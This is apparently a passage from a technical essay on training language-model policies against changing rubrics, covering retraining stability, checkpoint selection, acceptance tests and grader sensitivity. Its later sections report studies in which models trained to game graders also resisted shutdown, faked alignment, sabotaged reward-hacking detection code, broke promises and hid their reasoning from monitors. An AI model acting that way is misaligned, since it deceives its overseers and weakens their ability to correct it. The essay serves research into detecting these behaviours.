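$$\phi_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\phi} E_{z\sim D(\phi_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\phi) \qquad\qquad \phi_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_{\phi} E_{z\sim D(\phi)}\,\ell(z;\phi)$$

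A stable model is the best fit to the data it produces itself. An optimal model has the lowest loss once its effect on the data counts too. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data shift per unit of change in the model, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how fast the loss's gradient can change.

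Suppose a rubric writer sets the length allowance for an answer to the average length of the policy's recent answers, and the policy then writes 200 words plus half the allowance. Starting from an allowance of 200 words, the answers grow to 300 words, then 350, then 375, and eventually settle at 400. Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. If the policy instead wrote 200 words plus 1.2 times the allowance, the answers would grow without limit.

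The rubric fits the answers perfectly at 400 words, but 400 isn't necessarily a good length. If length is measured in hundreds of words, and the loss is half the squared mismatch between allowance and answer length plus half a point per hundred words for the reader's time, the loss at this stable point is 2. An allowance of 300 words produces 350-word answers and the minimum loss, about 1.88. Retraining never reaches this minimum because each round fits the rubric to the current answers, without accounting for how a smaller allowance would shorten them.

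Nobody can check the convergence condition for a real rubric writer, because its loss isn't convex and the policy's answers depend on every rubric it has trained on, not only the latest. The distinction between stable and optimal still applies, though. If the rubrics and the policy have both stopped changing, they fit each other, but the answers may still be poor.

The closest precedent for two learners that train against each other is coevolutionary computation, in which programs evolve by competing. Three common failures in that field are cycling, disengagement and mediocre stability. Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack made such failures easy to see in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001) by replacing the programs with numbers, so they could compare apparent progress with real progress.

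In one of their games, each player is a pair of numbers, and two players compete on the number where they differ less, with the higher value winning. If the numbers are scores for completeness and accuracy, answer P = (2, 8) beats Q = (6, 7) on accuracy, R = (3, 5) beats P on completeness, and Q beats R on accuracy. A learner that always moves to the winner goes from Q to P to R and back to Q, and every step looks like an improvement. Rubrics tailored to the answers being compared can cause this cycle, but a fixed rubric can't, because it gives each answer one score. EvoLM's rule would label the later answer as better at every step of the cycle.

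Disengagement happens when one side wins so easily that neither gets useful feedback. Advantage collapse works by the same mechanism, because the policy can't learn from a group of answers that all get the same score. In RACE, collapse nearly always happened because the answers satisfied the whole rubric. RLAC could disengage in the opposite way, if the critic found a real fault in every answer to a prompt and left the policy no successful answer to learn from.

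In mediocre stability, both sides keep earning reward without getting better. Throughout RACE's training, all eight answers scored at least 0.8 in about 75% of groups. The answers may have been good or the rubrics undemanding, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores. EvoLM and RACE seem more exposed to mediocre stability than RLAC, because their rubric writer loses no reward when the policy scores well on easy criteria, while RLAC's critic earns reward only by finding a real fault. The comparison with evolving programs is only an analogy, because a pretrained model starts with a good deal of information about what makes a good answer, and the penalty on drift keeps it from losing that information quickly.

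## Judging the finished policy

At the end of a run, the developer has to choose a checkpoint, find out whether it is better than the untrained model, and look for bad habits that could carry over to other tasks. If the rubric changed during training, the developer can't even choose a checkpoint by comparing logged scores, because the scores at step 200 and step 500 are based on different criteria.

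### Grading every checkpoint under every rubric

Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller studied a similar problem in *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), using simulations in which pursuers and evaders evolved against each other. The pursuers' success rate stays flat if both sides improve equally, and it rises if the evaders get worse, even when the pursuers have not improved. Cliff and Miller therefore tested the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from earlier generations.

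In rubric training, old rubrics replace the old opponents. Every checkpoint answers the same held-out prompts once, and the same grader scores the answers under each saved version of the rubric. The developer also fixes a rubric and a panel of graders before training as a frozen reference, and that panel scores the same answers. Cliff and Miller tested only against earlier opponents, but a developer can also grade early checkpoints under later rubrics.

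Suppose a developer trains against version 1 of a rubric and replaces it with version 2 shortly before saving the third checkpoint. The scores are:

| Checkpoint | Version 1 | Version 2 | Frozen reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Third | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

The training log shows 0.60, 0.75 and then 0.62, a drop of 0.13. Writing $S_v(c)$ for the score of checkpoint $c$ under version $v$, the drop splits into two parts:

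$$S_2(3)-S_1(2) = \underbrace{[S_2(2)-S_1(2)]}_{-0.07} + \underbrace{[S_2(3)-S_2(2)]}_{-0.06}$$

The stricter rubric accounts for 0.07 of the drop, since the second checkpoint's answers lose that much when only the rubric changes. The other 0.06 comes from a worse policy. The reference score also falls by 0.06, so the second checkpoint is the one to keep. A developer who looked only at the version 1 scores would have kept the third checkpoint.

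The split depends on which rubric measures the change in the policy. Under version 1, the policy improved by 0.10, and the change of rubric would then account for a drop of 0.23. Both splits add up to the same total, but the first is preferable because the reference and version 2 show the policy changing in the same direction. The rise under version 1 probably comes from a loophole that version 2 closed.

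If the score rises under both versions but falls under the reference, the two versions probably share a fault. If it rises under the newest version but falls under the old one, somebody has to read the answers to find out whether the policy lost a skill or only stopped doing something that never deserved points.

Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish between local progress (against current competitors), historical progress (against old ones) and global progress (against new ones). The rough equivalents in rubric training are scores on the newest rubric, the old rubrics and an outside reference, respectively. They report that earlier experiments in competitive evolution had usually ended in cycling and not produced long-term global progress. Good scores under all the old rubrics therefore don't guarantee good answers to new kinds of questions.

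If a method writes a separate rubric for each prompt, the developer has to save the rubric writer along with the policy and have each saved writer produce rubrics for the held-out prompts. If the writer normally sees the policy's answers, it should see answers from several checkpoints, because otherwise it will tailor the criteria to one of them. The criteria then have to stay the same for every checkpoint.

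Testing 20 checkpoints on 300 prompts with five rubric versions takes 6,000 answers from the policy and 30,000 grader calls. Those grader calls are about 3% of the number needed to train a policy in one of the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues. A reference panel of three models adds 18,000 calls, each more expensive than a grader call.

### How repeated selection wears out a reference

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reference score can inflate that score, even if reference scores never enter the reward. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and the reference scores each one with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest score will be about 0.037 too high on average. With 100 checkpoints, it will be about 0.050 too high. The second checkpoint in the example beat the first by only 0.08, so an error of this size matters. Grading the winner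 again on new prompts removes this upward bias.

Testing on new prompts doesn't remove a bias in the reference panel. If the panel overrates long answers, the checkpoint with the longest answers has an advantage on every set of prompts. Each further round of selection favours the candidates that suit the panel's preferences, and the developer needs different graders to notice the bias.

If developers rewrite a criterion every time the reference panel disagrees with the training grader, the panel's judgments shape the reward. The policy may then learn to satisfy the panel without ever receiving a score from it.

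Choosing one checkpoint out of 20 still influences the policy much less than training does. The choice can pass on at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information about the reference, while the training grader scores about a million answers. One such choice does little harm, but the influence builds up when a team uses the same reference to choose among rubrics, graders, dropout rates and dozens of runs.

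The usual solution is to have two references. The developer uses the development reference to monitor training and choose a checkpoint, then uses the acceptance reference once, on that checkpoint. The acceptance reference has different prompts and preferably different graders. If the policy fails and the developer trains again in response, the acceptance reference has influenced the next policy, so it needs replacing after a few such rounds.

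In Mahmoud's medical run with the weak grader, the panel's score and the HealthBench score peaked within 50 steps of each other. This agreement is more convincing than a peak in either score alone.

The graders in the two references should come from different companies where possible. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post about one of Anthropic's models, objects that most of the evaluators came from the same model family as the model they assessed. Their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

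### How far to trust graders over experts

Human experts are better judges of intended quality, but they are too slow to read every answer. Mahmoud and colleagues say that the panel members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agreed with each other on HealthBench and PRBench, a benchmark of professional questions. A panel member may therefore be roughly as reliable as another expert at marking a single criterion.

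Even if the panel usually agrees with experts on individual criteria, it can misjudge the difference between two models, because its errors can change as the policy does. If it overrates the trained policy's answers by 0.05 and the untrained model's by 0.02, it overstates the gain from training by 0.03.

A small number of expert ratings can correct for this. Let $\Delta P$ be the difference between the panel's ratings of the trained and untrained models' answers to one prompt, and $\Delta H$ the difference between the experts' ratings on the same scale. If the panel rates $N$ prompts and the experts rate a random $n$ of them, an estimate of the true gain is

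$$\hat\Delta = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta P_i + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\Delta H_i-\Delta P_i\right)$$

Suppose the panel reports a gain of 0.08 over 1,000 prompts, and the experts find a gain 0.03 smaller than the panel's on 100 of these prompts. The corrected gain is 0.05. If the standard deviation is 0.3 for the panel's differences and 0.2 for the corrections, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.01 to 0.09. The policy has probably improved, but the experts' sample is too small to estimate the gain precisely.

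### The acceptance test

The developer should write down the conditions for accepting the policy before seeing any results. Otherwise it is tempting to dismiss a comparison the policy fails as unimportant.

The test needs tasks that neither the policy nor the rubric writers have seen. Holding back some of the training prompts is not enough, because they tend to call for the same kinds of answers, and come with the same kinds of criteria, as the rest. For the policy that advises parents of feverish children, the test might include other childhood illnesses, messages that leave out the child's age, and questions with short right answers. Real messages from users are best, if the developer can get permission to use them.

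Experts then compare the chosen checkpoint's answers with the untrained model's. They see the answers in random order, without the rubric and without being told which model wrote which. They may still guess, because trained policies often write much longer answers. Length can also impress experts enough that they overlook errors, so it helps to have them mark false and dangerous claims separately from stating a preference. To find out whether the later part of training was worthwhile, the developer can also have the experts compare the chosen checkpoint with an earlier one.

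The number of comparisons matters. If experts prefer the trained policy in 56% of 200 comparisons, the 95% interval runs from 49% to 63%, so the two models could be equally good. With 400 comparisons and the same result, it runs from 51% to 61%. For scores, the developer should calculate the difference between the two checkpoints on each prompt and use

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference, $s_d$ its standard deviation across prompts and $n$ the number of prompts. In the earlier example, the reference score fell by 0.06 from the second checkpoint to the third. If $s_d$ is 0.3, the interval for the fall is 0.03 to 0.09 with 300 prompts. With 50 prompts it would be −0.02 to 0.14, and the developer couldn't be confident that the policy had become worse at all.

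An average score can't rule out rare harm. If experts find no dangerous dose in 300 answers that discuss medicine, the true rate could be as high as 1%. When there are no cases among $n$ answers, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$, so showing that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous takes about 3,000 answers with no cases. A developer who can't have that many answers checked could focus on prompts where dangerous mistakes are likely, although the rate among those prompts won't match the rate in normal use.

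Before claiming that a training method works, or using it again, a developer should repeat the run with different random seeds to see how much the result varies. This isn't necessary for releasing one particular policy, because the developer only needs to know that this policy is good. Suppose three runs improve the reference score by 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. The average gain is 0.05, but the 95% interval is −0.02 to 0.12. Five runs with the same average and spread would narrow it to 0.01 to 0.09. The two *Rubric Dropout* runs with identical settings differed by as much as the method's largest medical gain.

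### Whether gaming generalises

A policy can pass all of these tests and still may have learned a general habit of working out what a grader will reward and producing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking, which can be a narrow habit such as skipping difficult software tests. A reward-seeking policy could do well in an acceptance test for the same reason it did well in training, then behave differently when nobody seems to be grading.

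Taylor and colleagues looked for this kind of generalisation in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and three smaller models on more than a thousand examples of small tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. Each prompt explained how the answer would be graded, and each answer exploited that method. The models went on to game new tasks, prefer less knowledgeable graders when given a choice, and write reward functions that gave them high rewards. GPT-4.1 also showed unrelated bad behaviour, including fantasies about dictatorship and attempts to avoid being shut down, although the training examples were harmless. Taylor and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Their models learned gaming by imitating examples rather than discovering it through reinforcement learning.

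*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, using either prompts or invented documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. Once the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to programming rewards. It pretended to share its developers' aims in about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

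Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made the model behave well in chats but not in agentic tasks, where it acts through tools. Preventing the cheating, making the safety training more diverse, and using inoculation prompting all worked better. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt states that exploiting the reward is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the broader misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This suggests that the broader misbehaviour came less from the cheating itself than from the model learning to cheat against its developers' wishes.

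Højmark and colleagues caution that inoculation prompting can still lead to bad generalisation. They cite *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). According to its subtitle, common interventions can hide the misbehaviour behind contextual triggers. A developer who uses inoculation should therefore also test the finished policy on prompts that resemble the training prompts, where a hidden tendency is more likely to appear.

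None of these experiments trained a policy against a rubric. *School of Reward Hacks* comes closest, because its examples include writing tasks and loose grading methods. Anthropic's model tampered with tests, which is hard to mistake for honest work. A policy that pads its medical advice because the rubric rewards completeness may never treat this as cheating, so there is less reason to expect the padding to generalise. A policy that falsely claims to have met the rubric is closer to Anthropic's case. Whether either kind of rubric gaming leads to broader misbehaviour is an open question, and testing it on the models from the existing experiments would take fairly few resources.

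### Measuring sensitivity to the grader

Good behaviour alone can't show whether a policy seeks reward or tries to serve the user, because a grader usually rewards what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguish these motives by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune one copy of a model on documents describing a world in which the grader prefers, for example, double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They train a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. About 4,600 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, describe each side's preference. The documents describe only preferences, never how models behave, so the model can't simply copy behaviour it has read about.

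If $R$ is the share of answers with feature $f$, the measure is

$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the other party always wants the reverse of what the grader wants. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The opposing preference is necessary because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In early trials, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. After the model read that European law favors a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and it adopted the style.

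The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, all taken before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's preference influenced the model more as training went on, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

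Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing the task didn't make the model less honest than it already was. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did make the second copy keep its promises, and a developer who tested only that copy would have concluded that the model was honest.

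Models that had learned to cheat also scored higher on the measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models trained to tamper with software tests. In a test of whether they built lists with compact expressions or with loops, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5 the figures were 15 and 2. The documents never mentioned test tampering, so learning to cheat had apparently made both models more responsive to graders in general.

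The method has practical weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents and the training recipe many times before it worked reliably, so a low value on a new model may only mean that the documents had little effect. When they tried it on a model trained to please users, it wrongly favoured the grader on three of four tests, which they attribute to flaws in that model. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. They suggest that a sudden rise in the measure could warn of reward hacking while training is still running, but they haven't tested this.

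### Models that reason about being graded

Some models write about their graders without being asked. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model is in. During part of o3's capabilities training, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though it hadn't trained on alignment tasks. Reasoning about grading more broadly also increased in tests of engineering ability. In one alignment test, it increased even though the model's reasoning hadn't become longer.

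Later alignment training reduced metagaming unevenly. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples by release. On a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says this could mean either that the model behaved well for good reasons or that it had stopped writing its reasoning down.

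Some evidence also weighs against an alarming interpretation. OpenAI says metagaming is not harmful in itself. It ran some of the tests from Anthropic's experiment on o3 and found no misbehaviour. But successful reward hacking was rare during this part of o3's training, so the result is weak evidence about models that cheat often. The forum post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* doubts that the published transcripts show metagaming at all.

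Still, the pattern isn't confined to one model. OpenAI's summary of the reward-seeking study cites five reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation organisation METR on frontier models that reason about what a grader will reward. METR also reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed mainly motivated by understanding how its scorer worked. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) says that the model often reasons about being graded, sometimes without putting this into words. It also says that this awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment.

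Reading a policy's chain of thought isn't a sufficient check. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the model as unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

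A developer without access to a model's internals can try a simpler test. The developer gives the policy unfamiliar tasks from a user who clearly wants something useful. Half of the prompts say that a program will score the answer by counting keywords, and the other half say that a nurse will read it. Suppose the trained policy stuffs 30% of its answers with keywords in the first case and 10% in the second, while the untrained model does so in 12% and 8%. Mentioning the program raises the rate by 20 percentage points for the trained policy and 4 for the untrained model, so training has increased sensitivity to the grader by 16 points.

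A small difference would be less informative. Højmark and colleagues found that when a prompt openly states a grader's preference, models sometimes recognise the test and side with the user because they expect graders to reward that. Experts should therefore also ask the policy the same questions in two formats, one that looks like ordinary use and one that matches the training prompts, and compare the answers. If the answers to the ordinary-looking messages are clearly worse, the policy's good behaviour may depend on signs that somebody is grading.

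When a policy fails these checks, training it further against the visible symptoms is risky. OpenAI warns that this may only teach a model to avoid detection. An earlier checkpoint may be safer, even if its quality is somewhat lower, because o3 became more sensitive to graders as training went on. The developer would have to run the acceptance test again on that checkpoint.
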